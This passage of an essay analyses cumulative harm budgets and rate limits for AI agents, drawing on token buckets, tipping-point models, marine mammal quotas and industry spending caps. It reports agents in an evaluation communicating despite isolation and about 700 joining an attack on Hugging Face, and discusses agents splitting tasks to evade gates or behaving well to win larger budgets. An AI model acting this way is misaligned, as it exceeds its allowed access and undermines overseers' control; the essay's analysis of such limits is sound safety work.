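| 100 in the previous 24 hours | 100 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Token bucket, *b* = 20 and *r* = 80 | 20 | 100 | 2,420 |

If QEMU had given each account a bucket of ten tokens and added two a day, the sender of the 120 reports could have filed ten at once but would have needed 55 days to file the other 110.

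A token bucket can also work as a stock limit on a backlog. Suppose a project has one bucket for all its reports and sets *r* to the number its maintainers clear in a day. Each report adds one to the backlog and takes one token. Each day, the maintainers clear *r* reports and *r* tokens return. The backlog always equals the number of missing tokens, so it can never exceed *b*.

If a harm fades by a fixed fraction *d* each day, a limit that allows a steady rate of *r* a day plus bursts of up to *b* keeps the total from ever exceeding *b* + *r*/*d*. In the example with a 30-day half-life and a cap of 100, allowing bursts of 20 units lowers the safe steady rate from 2.3 to about 1.8 units a day.

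Work that a limit holds back might also arrive all at once when the limit resets. The curl project tested this by accident when it accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) writes that maintainers felt relieved within days and caught up on other work, but he thought a month's worth of reports might arrive when the project reopened. The first came after 30 minutes, but only seven had come by the end of the week, according to his weekly email, *Daniel's week* (August 8, 2026). That was about the same rate as in May.

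That is reassuring, but it is one case, and most of the senders were presumably people, who could lose interest or turn to another project. A fleet of agents waiting for a published reset time would be much more likely to act all at once. The pause also couldn't remove any flaws from curl. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them severe, and a longer pause would have left such flaws unfixed for longer.

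### Harm from going too fast

Limiting the rate helps to limit the total, but speed can also do damage when the total is safe. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) explains that the mathematician Peter Ashwin and colleagues distinguished three ways a system can tip from one stable state into another. The pressure on the system may reach a level that makes its current state unstable. Random shocks may push the system out of its current state. Or the pressure may change too quickly for the system to follow, which is called rate-induced tipping.

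*Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert* (2022) uses a small model from Ashwin's work to show how this happens:

d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + *y*)² − 1

Here *x* is the state of the system and *y* is the pressure on it, which rises from 0 to 3. If the pressure stops at any level, *x* has a resting point at −1 − *y* and returns there after a small disturbance. Above a point of no return at 1 − *y*, two units higher, *x* grows without limit. A system at its resting point is therefore safe at any fixed pressure from 0 to 3.

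As the pressure rises, both points move down, and *x* follows with a delay. If the pressure rises slowly, *x* stays near its resting point, but if it rises quickly, the point of no return drops below *x* before *x* has caught up, and the system runs away. With the S-shaped rise in this model, this happens if, and only if, the pressure's peak rate of increase exceeds 3 units per unit of time.

A stock limit of 3 would not prevent this failure, because the pressure never exceeds 3. A rate limit alone would not prevent the first kind of tipping, because slow growth can still reach a dangerous level. A system that could fail in either way needs both limits.

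Something similar might happen to a group of people. A project could probably cope with five times as many reports if the increase took ten years, because it would have time to recruit and train reviewers, but at curl the increase took about two years. Stenberg, who already worked 50 hours a week, was working more than ever and worried about his colleagues. If some reviewers quit from overwork, the others would have even more to do, and the team could fail under a load that a bigger team would have managed. But curl's team recovered after a month off, and the mathematics gives no critical rate for a team of volunteers.

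Fast change can also hide danger of the first kind. When pressure rises steadily, a system may stay near its old state for some time after that state has become unstable, so a few weeks without trouble at a new level are weak evidence that the level is safe.

### Harms that partly fade

Trust usually recovers as people have good experiences, which suggests a rate limit. But a maintainer who has stopped reading contributions from strangers won't have any good experiences with them, so recovery may stop once trust falls far enough. In the model, *d* would shrink as *S* grows, and a rate that was safe at first would become unsafe. Harm to trust therefore needs a stock limit as well as a rate limit, with the stock limit set below the point where recovery might stop.

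The evidence from open source is fairly mild so far. Zorz reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, in which more than half of the maintainers said that AI had done nothing for trust in their community. Chiang cites a site that tracks the AI policies of 221 large projects, of which 24 ban AI-generated contributions and most of the rest accept AI help under conditions. GitHub's rules also let strangers earn trust, since a project can exempt people from its cap once they have had enough changes accepted.

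Market concentration may keep growing even if AI agents stop favouring the largest supplier and *r* falls to zero, because a company with many customers can often offer a better product and so attract more. In the model, a growth term *gS* replaces the fading term. A rate limit only delays this growth. A stock limit on the supplier's share works better, but somebody may also need the power to reduce a share that is already too large.

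Dependence on AI is harder to classify. People who stop practising a skill can often relearn it within months, so the harm fades as long as experts remain to teach them. After the last experts retire, recovery could take a generation. An organization could limit how much work it hands to AI each year, to give people time to adapt, and keep a minimum number of staff who still do the work themselves.

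### Budgets that never renew

If a harm never fades, the stock limit has to be a lifetime cap, and a system that keeps causing the harm will eventually use it up. Renewing the budget prevents this, but then total harm is no longer capped. A patient attacker used these renewals to get 72 percent of a campaign through Mohammadi's budget, and AUP's epochs have the same weakness.

An agent that has used up its budget could still take harmless actions, but not one that does a little lasting harm and prevents a lot, such as deleting the only copy of a file to stop a leak. The designer could reserve part of the budget for such cases and require a person's approval to use it.

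A shrinking allowance would also help. If the agent may use a tenth of what remains of its 100 units each year, it gets 10 units in the first year, 9 in the second and 8.1 in the third. After ten years it has used about 65. The budget never runs out, though the allowance eventually becomes too small for most purposes.

A new model should normally inherit the old one's balance. If a company replaces its model every six months and each new model starts with 100 units, the company can cause 2,000 units of lasting harm in ten years. Tying the budget to the company, or to whatever the cap protects, prevents this. A safer successor then starts with a smaller budget because of what its predecessor did. That seems acceptable, because the damage is still there and the safer model will use less budget for the same work. The number of units deducted for each action would need a fresh estimate, but the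 past total should stay.

New companies are a harder case. If older firms have used most of a shared cap, a newcomer gets very little, however careful it is. Giving the newcomer a full budget would exceed the cap, and would also let an old firm start again under a new name.

Whether unused budget should carry over also depends on how the harm fades. An archivist's free hour on Monday is no use on Friday, so most unused allowance for staff time should expire. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter in a networking textbook, specifies that a token bucket discards any overflow, which makes this automatic. For lasting harms, carrying over unused budget doesn't change the lifetime total, and it removes the incentive to use up an allowance before it expires. But it allows a large burst later, so a separate rate limit is still useful.

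Finally, somebody has to decide when a budget may be renewed. The company that profits from the agents has a clear reason to be generous. GitHub lets each project set its own daily total and choose whom to exempt, so the people who bear the load control the limit. They can also raise it when they have more capacity, as the kernel's security team could after bringing in more maintainers. If agents delete records that have no copies, neither recovery nor new capacity can justify a renewal, so renewing the budget means accepting more loss.

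## How should a limit be set when the dangerous level is unknown?

The stock limits discussed so far were set below a known danger threshold, such as 100 units. Often nobody knows where the threshold is, and the only certain way to find it is to cross it. Whoever sets the cap then has to start by guessing where the threshold might be.

Suppose it lies somewhere between 0 and *M*, with every level equally likely. If the total has reached *s* without disaster, the threshold must be between *s* and *M*, so adding another *d* units carries a risk of

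*d*/(*M* − *s*)

If *M* is 1,000, the first 50 units carry a 5 percent risk, and 50 units added at a level of 500 carry a 10 percent risk. Someone who accepts a total risk of *a* at the start has to stop at *aM*, which is 50 units when *a* is 5 percent.

Going slowly doesn't reduce the risk in this model. Only the highest level matters, so the risk of reaching 50 is 5 percent whether a company gets there in one jump or in fifty steps. The company also can't accept another 5 percent risk every time nothing goes wrong. That plan would take it to 50, then to 97.5, and after 14 rounds to about 512. Judged from the start, the plan has a 51 percent chance of disaster.

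The answer depends heavily on the initial guess.

| Belief about the threshold | Highest level with a 5 percent risk |
|---|---|
| Between 1 and 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely | 1.4 |
| Between 0 and 1,000, all levels equally likely | 50 |
| Between 0 and 1,000, most likely near 500 and steadily less likely on both sides | 158 |
| Between 500 and 1,000, all levels equally likely | 525 |

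The risk tolerance is the same in every row, but the highest cap is more than 300 times the lowest. The first row may best describe what people know about a new kind of harm, since they often don't know even the order of magnitude of the dangerous level.

A fixed tolerance also ignores what the activity is worth. Suppose that each unit brings £1,000 of benefit, and that crossing the threshold ends the activity and costs a further £*L*. With all levels up to 1,000 equally likely, the next unit is worth adding as long as

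1,000 > *L*/(1,000 − *s*)

If a disaster would cause a loss of £600,000, the company should stop at 400 units. If the loss would be £900,000, it should stop at 100, and if the loss would be £1 million or more, it should never start. With a £600,000 loss, stopping at 400 gives the best average result but carries a 40 percent chance of disaster. If nobody can estimate the loss in money, a cap on the probability of disaster is easier to defend.

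### Staying put or trying again

If the loss would be £600,000, a company that has already reached 500 units shouldn't add more. It has no reason to go back either, because every level up to 500 has turned out to be safe. *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994) proves a more general version of this. Its example is an underground water supply that becomes useless if it falls below an unknown level, perhaps because salt water gets in. Water also flows into the supply, so a manager can stop the level from falling by pumping out no more than flows in.

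If the manager knew the critical level, there would be a single best level to aim for from any starting point. When the manager doesn't know it, there is a range of levels at which it is best to stay at the current level. Pumping more would be worthwhile if the critical level were known to be safely lower, but the expected loss from finding out by pumping is too high. Two towns with identical water supplies could therefore both be right to settle at different levels, just because one pumped more in the past.

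When a dangerous threshold may lie ahead, the best policy can be to slow down rather than stop at once. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) simulates a climate policymaker who learns about a tipping point by watching how the climate responds in each period. The possibility of tipping points lowered optimal peak warming by up to 0.5°C. In an earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), it raised the optimal near-term carbon tax by up to 45 percent. These changes are substantial, but the policymaker still lets the climate warm to levels it hasn't reached before, because cutting emissions faster would cost more than the reduction in risk is worth.

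All this changes if people can undo the damage. *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014) studies a pollutant that does damage only while it is above a fixed but unknown level, and a manager who can reverse the damage at a cost. Crossing the threshold yields information that improves later decisions. Under the best plan, the manager can cross the same threshold several times before they stop experimenting. A manager who cares less about the future should experiment less, since the benefits of learning come later.

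Suppose a server crashes above some number of simultaneous requests between 0 and 1,000, and restarting it takes a minute. An engineer can try 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and find the limit to within one request in about ten trials. About five of those trials will crash the server, which does little harm if the tests run at night. The same procedure would be reckless if each crash deleted the archive's catalogue.

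Caution means stopping when the harm would be irreversible and come without warning. Small steps are useful when people can repair the damage or see some of it early enough to turn back.

### Damage that appears late

The water manager and the engineer both learn immediately whether they have crossed the threshold. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) instead models an unknown threshold whose crossing the planner can't observe. Crossing it triggers a catastrophe that occurs only after a random delay. Ice sheets may behave like this, and so may species that survive for a while after losing the habitat they need, which biologists call an extinction debt.

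The planner therefore has to keep track of what Liski and Salanié call the legacy of the past: the probability that earlier actions have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it hasn't yet occurred. Suppose a company makes a single increase with a 10 percent risk of crossing the threshold, and the average delay is five years. After *t* quiet years, the legacy is

0.1e^(−*t*/5) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−*t*/5))

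This is 8.3 percent after one year, 3.9 percent after five and 1.5 percent after ten. One quiet year is only slightly reassuring.

Now suppose the company raises its level by 50 units a year, in a range of 1,000, because nothing has gone wrong. Right after the fifth increase, there is a 92 percent chance that it has seen no catastrophe. If it has seen none, there is still about a 19 percent chance that one is already on its way. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which passing a tipping point makes a later catastrophe more likely. It calls the good news from having survived so far a "pseudo-learning effect".

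A planner's best response to a high legacy depends on whether retreating would still help. Liski and Salanié compare the situation to skating on thin ice. After the first crack, the skater can still turn back, and will be better off close to the shore when the ice breaks. Where retreat greatly reduces the damage, a planner with a high enough legacy does best to cut back sharply and wait. If nothing happens for long enough, the planner can return to the old level. A higher legacy calls for a deeper cut and a longer wait.

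Where retreat hardly helps, the result is more disturbing. The planner goes on increasing the level until

benefit of one more unit = *k*[(1 − *π*)*hD* + *πD*′]

Here *π* is the legacy, *h* is the risk per unit of crossing the threshold if nobody has crossed it yet, and *D* is the damage from a catastrophe. *D*′ is the extra damage that one more unit adds to a catastrophe already on its way. The factor *k* is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for longer delays because the planner discounts later losses. When *D*′ is small, a higher legacy lowers the right-hand side, so the planner goes further. In one pandemic example, the planner should tolerate an infection level of 50 if certain that nothing has been triggered, and 110 if certain that collapse is coming. In a model of carbon emissions, a high enough legacy makes it best to emit without limit.

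This fatalism is rational only if its assumptions are true. An AI developer could always claim that we have already passed the threshold, and one who would bear little of the damage has an obvious reason to believe it. The argument also fails if stopping the agents would reduce the eventual harm. That seems likely for many harms from AI, such as the spread of flawed code or dependence on one supplier, because each additional system that relies on the code or the supplier adds to the damage.

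### A legal limit that doesn't require the threshold

American law limits deaths in a way that avoids guessing the threshold directly. Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act, the government calculates how many whales, dolphins or seals people may kill by accident each year, mostly in fishing gear. The limit for each population, called potential biological removal, is

minimum population × ½ × maximum growth rate × recovery factor

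For 1,000 animals with a maximum growth rate of 4 percent and a recovery factor of 0.5, the limit is 1,000 × 0.02 (half the maximum growth rate) × 0.5, or 10 deaths a year.

The minimum population accounts for uncertainty in the count. It is the 20th percentile of the estimate, so the true population is probably larger. A survey with a best estimate of 1,181 animals and a standard error of 20 percent gives a minimum of 1,000. With a standard error of 80 percent, the same best estimate gives 653, and the limit falls from 10 deaths to 6.5. Fishers therefore have a reason to want more precise surveys, which would not raise the limit if it were based on the best estimate.

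The maximum growth rate is how fast a small population can grow when food and space are plentiful. Biologists often don't know it for a particular population, so they use defaults of 4 percent for whales and dolphins and 12 percent for seals and sea lions. The rule halves the rate because growth slows as a population fills its habitat. In the simplest model, a population at half its natural maximum size grows at half its maximum rate, so removing animals at that rate would keep it at that size.

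The recovery factor, which ranges from 0.1 to 1, allows for errors that the other terms don't cover and helps depleted populations recover. In the simple model, a factor of 0.5 lets the population settle at three quarters of its natural maximum instead of half. For an endangered species, the factor is usually 0.1, which would reduce the limit in the example to two deaths.

Paul Wade's *Calculating Limits to the Allowable Human-Caused Mortality of Cetaceans and Pinnipeds* (1998) tested the rule by simulation. Wade set two criteria, each to be met by at least 95 percent of simulated populations. Populations that started at their most productive level had to be at or above it after 20 years, and those that started at 30 percent of their natural maximum had to recover to that level within 100 years. The rule met both criteria when it used the 20th percentile of the population estimate. When Wade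 added plausible biases to the data, a recovery factor of 0.5 was enough to meet them again.

An impact budget could be tested the same way. Its designers would simulate many possible worlds with different thresholds and incorrect charges, and keep only a rule that works in nearly all of them. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's runs with incorrect charges were a step in this direction. But whale biologists can use a population's growth rate to predict how fast it will recover, and they can count the whales again every few years. Many harms from AI have no comparable recovery rate or regular count, so a simulation would mostly test the designers' own assumptions.

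### When several developers share one limit

Groups also find it harder to stay below a threshold when they don't know exactly where it is. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) with groups of ten students playing for money. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips to prevent a disaster, ten that cost €0.10 each and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each player €0.05. If the group contributed too little, everyone lost €15. Before contributing, players could discuss targets only through non-binding proposals and pledges.

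In some groups, the players knew they needed 150 chips. In others, the number was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the players learned it only after contributing. Most groups with a known threshold avoided the disaster. Most groups with an uncertain threshold contributed fewer than 100 chips, which was too few to avoid it in any case. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

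The payoffs explain why. If everyone gives 15 chips towards a known threshold of 150, a player who withholds an expensive chip saves €0.95 but loses €15 because the group falls short. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, withholding a chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs that player €0.15 on average. A player who pays €1 for a chip then gets back only €0.20, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group.

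With these payoffs, the expected loss from withholding a chip exceeds the saving only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 40 would still leave players with an incentive to withhold chips. In a later experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that behaviour changed markedly around such a dividing line.

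AI developers who share a limit could face the same temptation. If five companies know only that serious harm begins somewhere between 100 and 200 units, each can reason that its own last unit will probably make no difference. They could agree on a definite cap, such as 100 units, and penalize any company that exceeds its share. Each company would then be certain of the penalty, even though the dangerous level was still unknown. The agreement would need outside enforcement because exceeding the cap would not automatically cause harm.

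Delays might make cooperation somewhat easier. Liski and Salanié describe a two-country example in which one country's commitment to stop emitting can lead the other to stop too. In many shared-resource problems, such a commitment would instead encourage the other country to take more.

### Raising an AI's budget step by step

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for changing what it could achieve. To choose the budget *N* for this design, Turner suggests in *Towards a New Impact Measure* starting with a tiny budget, raising it slowly, and stopping as soon as the agent is useful. Nobody knows which new plans each increase will make attractive to the agent, so raising the budget further adds unnecessary risk.

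In the simple model, this procedure limits the overshoot but not the rest of the risk. If an agent becomes useful at a budget of 300 and the threshold could be anywhere up to 1,000, the designer has to accept at least a 30 percent risk, however slowly the budget rises. Turner hopes that a good impact measure assigns catastrophes a much higher impact than useful plans.

*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) works out how much more impact disastrous plans must have than useful ones. In the earlier example, an agent can free disk space by deleting an old backup, a plan with a task score of 0.8 and an impact of 10 units. A plan's value is its score minus its impact divided by *N*, so deleting the backup beats doing nothing once *N* exceeds 12.5. If the agent could also erase the archive's whole catalogue, which would free more space and score 1 but have an impact of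 100 units, that would become the better plan only when *N* exceeds 450. A designer who raises *N* by one at a time would see useful work at 13 and have more than 400 further steps before the agent erased the catalogue.

But suppose the measure misses most of the harm and assigns erasing the catalogue an impact of only 12 units. At *N* = 12 the agent does nothing, and at *N* = 13 it erases the catalogue. It never deletes just the backup, so the designer has no useful plan to stop at.

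Armstrong and Levinstein warned of this in 2015. They wrote that a designer might relax the penalty over a million steps while the AI does nothing, and that the next step could skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous. They also doubted that a safe range always exists. If people learn that the AI has done anything at all, the news might affect economic policy or the future of AI research, so even a modest action could count as a large impact.

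A hard cap on impact avoids the jump in this example. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan within its cap would delete the backup at a cap of 10 or 11, and erase the catalogue only at 12. That leaves very little room, but the designer would see the useful plan first. But when the measure is accurate, the penalty leaves more room, because the agent can erase the catalogue at 100 units under the hard cap, compared with 450 under the penalty.

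Some experimental evidence suggests that a safe range can exist. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested different penalty strengths in simulated worlds. With a strong enough penalty, the agent never finished its task. In a world where it had to get past a crate, a very weak penalty led to side effects such as pushing the crate into a corner for good. At strengths in between, the agent could reach the goal without these side effects. They concluded that designers can seemingly lower the penalty until the agent becomes effective. But these worlds were tiny, each had one side effect that they had chosen in advance, and they could restart the simulation after a mistake.

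People may also keep raising the budget when they should stop. In his 2018 post, Turner accepted an objection from the researcher Abram Demski that greedy people could abuse the scheme, since they can always expect slightly more useful work from a slightly larger budget. He saw no automatic way to find the lowest budget that works. A developer could at least write down in advance what counts as useful, and have someone who doesn't profit from the agent approve each increase.

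An agent might also behave well on a small budget to get a larger one. Turner expected the agent to do the best it could with its current budget instead, because it would have no reason to cooperate with a later version. This reasoning assumes that the agent cares only about its current task and period, which is hard to verify.

### Exploring only where harm changes smoothly

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a more formal method for raising a setting without crossing a known limit on harm. SafeOpt starts from at least one setting already known to be safe. It uses measurements to estimate a range of results for each untested setting, and it tries a new setting only if even the pessimistic end of that range is acceptable.

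Raising a limit safely requires a bound on how quickly harm can change. Suppose a public office can tolerate a delay of 60 minutes, and each extra request per hour adds at most half a minute. If the delay at 100 requests an hour is at most 20 minutes, the office can safely try up to (60 − 20)/0.5 = 80 more. If the delay at 180 requests turns out to be at most 30 minutes, it can add another 60. The steps shrink as the delay approaches 60 minutes, so when it reaches 50, the office can add only 20 more requests an hour.

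SafeOpt's guarantee holds with high probability if its assumptions about smoothness and measurement error are right. A true threshold violates the smoothness assumption. If the office's software works normally at 200 requests an hour and crashes at 201, the change is too abrupt to fit any modest limit on the rate of change, and measurements below 200 give no warning. SafeOpt would also treat a setting that causes delayed damage as safe until the damage appeared. It can miss a better safe setting, too, if that setting can be reached only through others it can't show to be safe.

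Before using a method like this on AI agents, a designer has to find something measurable that worsens gradually. Staff delay might qualify, but the number of catalogues lost would not, because it stays at zero until the first loss.

### Signs of a threshold ahead

Slower recovery is one of the more useful warning signs. Near some tipping points, a system takes longer and longer to return to normal after a small disturbance, an effect called critical slowing down. For example, suppose a team can answer 100 letters a day, and a news story brings in 200 extra letters at once. The closer the team's usual load is to 100 letters a day, the longer it will take to clear the backlog.

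| Ordinary letters per day | Days to clear the extra 200 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4 |
| 90 | 20 |
| 98 | 100 |

The team eventually answers every letter in all three cases, so its record shows no failure, but its recovery time shows how close it is to its capacity of 100 letters a day. A company that wanted to raise its agents' limit could hold each new level until the team had recovered from a busy day, and stop raising it if recovery took too long. The waits between increases would have to grow as the team neared capacity, when a fixed schedule would raise the limit too fast.

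It is often better to ask the people who would know, since the team probably knows how many letters it can answer, just as an engineer may know how much memory a server has. Where nobody knows, a trial on one office can reveal a threshold before thousands of offices cross theirs, if the offices are similar and a failure in one doesn't spread. Developers can also push a disposable copy of a system until it breaks. Opening a few hundred thousand attachments on a copy of the archive's catalogue would reveal far more about the attachment that might crash its old software than years without an accident would.

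## Which cumulative limits on AI systems exist in practice?

The easiest cumulative limit for a company to put on its AI agents today is a limit on spending. Providers charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of one, and a single task can take hundreds of calls to a model. Software companies have therefore built budgets that cap the money, tokens or time an agent can use. These budgets have the same parts as an impact budget, including a charge, a principal and a period, but they don't measure harm.

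### Spending limits for agents

Docker's *Budget*, a documentation page for software that runs teams of agents, describes optional caps on dollars, tokens, and the time that agents spend working. A developer can set one budget for all the agents and create named budgets for particular agents to share. Two agents that list the same three-cent budget have three cents between them. Docker points out that a run could otherwise multiply its cap by starting more agents.

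When a budget runs out, the run stops, and somebody has to edit the settings to raise the cap. The software checks the total only between turns, so the last turn can exceed the cap. In one example, a run stops after spending $0.0312 against a cap of $0.0300.

Each new session starts with a fresh budget, so 4,000 sessions capped at 50 cents each could spend $2,000. This is tolerable for money because the developer gets the bill. A harm budget that worked this way would have let all 4,000 emails through to the town archive, and the archive would have borne the harm. The dollar total also leaves out any model the software has no price for, though the software warns the developer. A harm budget that counted actions as zero when nobody had estimated their harm would leave out the least understood ones.

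Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises developers in *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* to cap spending for each cycle of an agent's reasoning, each task and each day. Only the daily cap covers multiple tasks. As spending nears that cap, the software should slow the agents down and reserve hard cutoffs for single sessions that have run out of control. AWS also recommends running the checks before each call and outside the agent, so that prompts can't bypass them.

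Microsoft describes a system called TokenOps that counts and caps spending on each run, meaning everything done for one task from the first model call to the last. At about 80 percent of the cap, TokenOps moves the agents to a cheaper model and shortens their prompts. It then checks whether the next call would fit within the remaining budget at its highest possible cost, and shortens or refuses the call if not. At the cap, the run stops until an operator restarts it.

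Because of a bug in an early version, two agents in separate programs each kept their own count and could together spend $4 under a $2 cap. The developers fixed this with a shared ledger. By default, each program still checks a local copy and updates the shared ledger just after each call, which is fast but can let parallel agents overspend. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call.

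| | Docker | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Dollars, tokens or working time | Dollars, reasoning cycles and tool calls | Dollars, with separate limits on steps and parallel calls |
| Principal | All agents in a session, or those that share a named budget | The agent | All agents working on one task |
| Period | One session | One cycle, one task and one day | One run |
| At the cap | The run stops until someone edits the settings | Slower work, or a cutoff for a runaway session | A cheaper model first, then a stop until an operator restarts the run |

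### Why cost is a poor substitute for harm

Suppose an agent spends one cent writing each email to the archive. The 4,000 emails then cost their senders $40 in total and take up 667 hours of the archive's time. A cap as low as ten cents per user would not have stopped any of them. Deleting the archive's only backup may take an agent just one short command, which costs far less than harmlessly reading old parish registers all day.

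A spending cap loosely limits harm. An agent with $5 can't send more than 500 one-cent emails. But the limit gets weaker as agents get more efficient. In 27 test runs, TokenOps cut average spending from $0.068 to $0.014 per run, and the share of runs that finished within the cap rose from 67 to 96 percent. If each run sent one email, the same budget would now allow almost five times as many emails.

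Limiting spending could make harm more likely. TokenOps switches to a cheaper model when a run gets close to its spending cap, and the cheaper model might be more likely to make a harmful mistake, such as deleting the wrong file. Microsoft acknowledges that a cost cap can't be used to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

Limits on tool calls count actions, but they count a search the same as a deletion. GitHub's caps on vulnerability reports and pull requests are closer to an impact budget, because they count submissions that take up maintainers' time, and maintainers can set some of the caps.

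### One choice for everyone who might ask

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what Anthropic wants from its Claude models, suggests an alternative to counting impacts. Claude should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. The document describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices".

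In one example, somebody asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can probably answer. Other tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the help.

The reasoning can be put as a formula. Let *f* be the share of users who would misuse an answer, *h* the harm from each misuse, and *b* the benefit to each of the other users. Answering everybody is worthwhile if

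(1 − *f*)*b* > *fh*

If *b* is £1 and one user in 1,000 would misuse the answer, the model should answer as long as a misuse does less than £999 of harm. The policy is the same for a thousand users as for a million, because the number of users multiplies both sides of the formula and cancels out.

Suppose each misuse does £500 of harm, so that the expected harm per answer is 50p. The policy is to answer all million users, which produces £999,000 of benefit and about £500,000 of harm. A harm budget of £100,000 would instead stop the answers after the first 200,000, preventing about £400,000 of harm but losing about £800,000 of benefit. The budget therefore makes things worse if each misuse does the same harm as the last. It makes sense only if the harm gets worse as it accumulates, or if society has some other reason to refuse more than £100,000 of it.

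Choosing by policy needs no ledger, no messages between copies, and no way to verify who owns which agent. Askell and colleagues think it can also help when a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. A per-action gate would pass each piece, but a model that considers who would plausibly send such a message may detect their purpose.

The same document also covers two cumulative effects that tracking each user separately would miss: influence on opinion and illegitimate power. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, so Anthropic wants it to be careful about this. People who tried to seize power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as filling one, or perhaps many, of those roles and to refuse. A single refusal might achieve little, but if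 every copy refuses, which their similarity makes more likely, a would-be dictator loses the whole workforce.

If one copy of Claude wrongly concludes that it should act on its own against a suspected fraud, other copies may make the same mistake in other conversations. Askell and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring that Claude raise concerns or decline to continue.

#### What a policy can't do about a flood

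Suppose each of the archive's 4,000 agents chooses a policy by considering everyone who might be sending a similar email. If the policy is to send, the archive gets 4,000 emails, and if it is to refuse, the archive gets none, although it has time for 24. The agents could do better by each sending its email with a probability of 0.6 percent. The archive would then get 24 emails on average, but it would get more than 24 about 45 percent of the time. To bring this below 5 percent, the agents would have to lower the probability to about 0.43 percent, for an average of 17 emails.

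They would also need to know that there are 4,000 of them. If only 400 people had asked, the same policy would result in fewer than two emails, or 170 if 40,000 had asked. A shared count lets the first 24 emails through and holds the next one, whoever sends it, without relying on a guess about the number of senders.

The copies may not be good at choosing at random either. Ezaki and colleagues found that copies given the same random identifier usually all made the same choice. Ordinary software could make the random choice instead, but a developer who adds that software could probably add a counter too.

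A developer that considers only its own users could also underestimate how many agents are about to do the same thing, because other developers' models may act similarly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies.

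#### Scope and refusal

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to make a model's mistakes less damaging. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies this to agents, which have to fill in details the user left out while carefully controlling their effects on the world. A user could turn such bounds into a small budget by setting a number, such as at most 20 emails. But that limit would apply to one user's task, and someone would still have to add up the totals across tasks.

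Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This rule matters for any budget because an agent whose action is refused could try to split it up or ask another agent to do it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

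### Hundreds of agents acting together

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

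This case differs from the flood of emails because breaking into someone else's computers is wrong even if only one agent does it. A working side constraint or per-action gate would have been enough, without a budget.

But the incident shows how badly a limit on each agent can fail when agents cooperate, since 700 agents would have had 700 allowances. A limit on the whole evaluation would have avoided this, provided the agents couldn't alter the count. It might also have worked as an alarm, since 700 agents doing the same unusual thing should be easier to notice than one.

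Choosing by policy offers less protection here because it relies on each copy's judgement about what all of them should do. If that judgement is faulty, the copies will settle on the same bad policy.

### Public rules and proposals

Sahoo's framework for military agents contains an impact budget, which deducts an amount for each tool call according to how hard its effects are to reverse. This amount is a much closer measure of harm than dollars or tokens are. But each mission starts with a new budget, which is the same weakness Docker's sessions have. A group of drones with a cap of 25 units per mission could use 1,000 units over 40 missions, and some of the damage from the first mission would still remain during the last. The operational commander, who sets the cap, can also replenish the budget during a mission. That may be necessary in a battle, but it leaves the decision to somebody who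 needs the mission to succeed. A separate limit for the whole campaign, set by someone else, would deal with both problems, but it is still only a proposal.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by whether harm can spread widely through the products built on it. As adopted, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. This threshold is a cumulative total of computing rather than harm, and developers may exceed it. Those that do have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

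The European Commission can also put a model in this category for other reasons, including its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. Two similar models with 9,000 business users each would be below that threshold, although together they would have 18,000.

None of these limits adds up harm across rival companies. The five companies that each kept to 240 minutes a day at the archive would comply with every system described above. A cap across companies would have legal precedent, since the American limit on accidental whale deaths covers a whole population of whales, not each fishing company. But no one can count the minutes that AI agents take from public offices the way inspectors can count dead whales. The EU's incident reports could provide a total for some harms, because they come from many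 developers. They would not help the archive, since none of the 4,000 polite emails is a serious incident.

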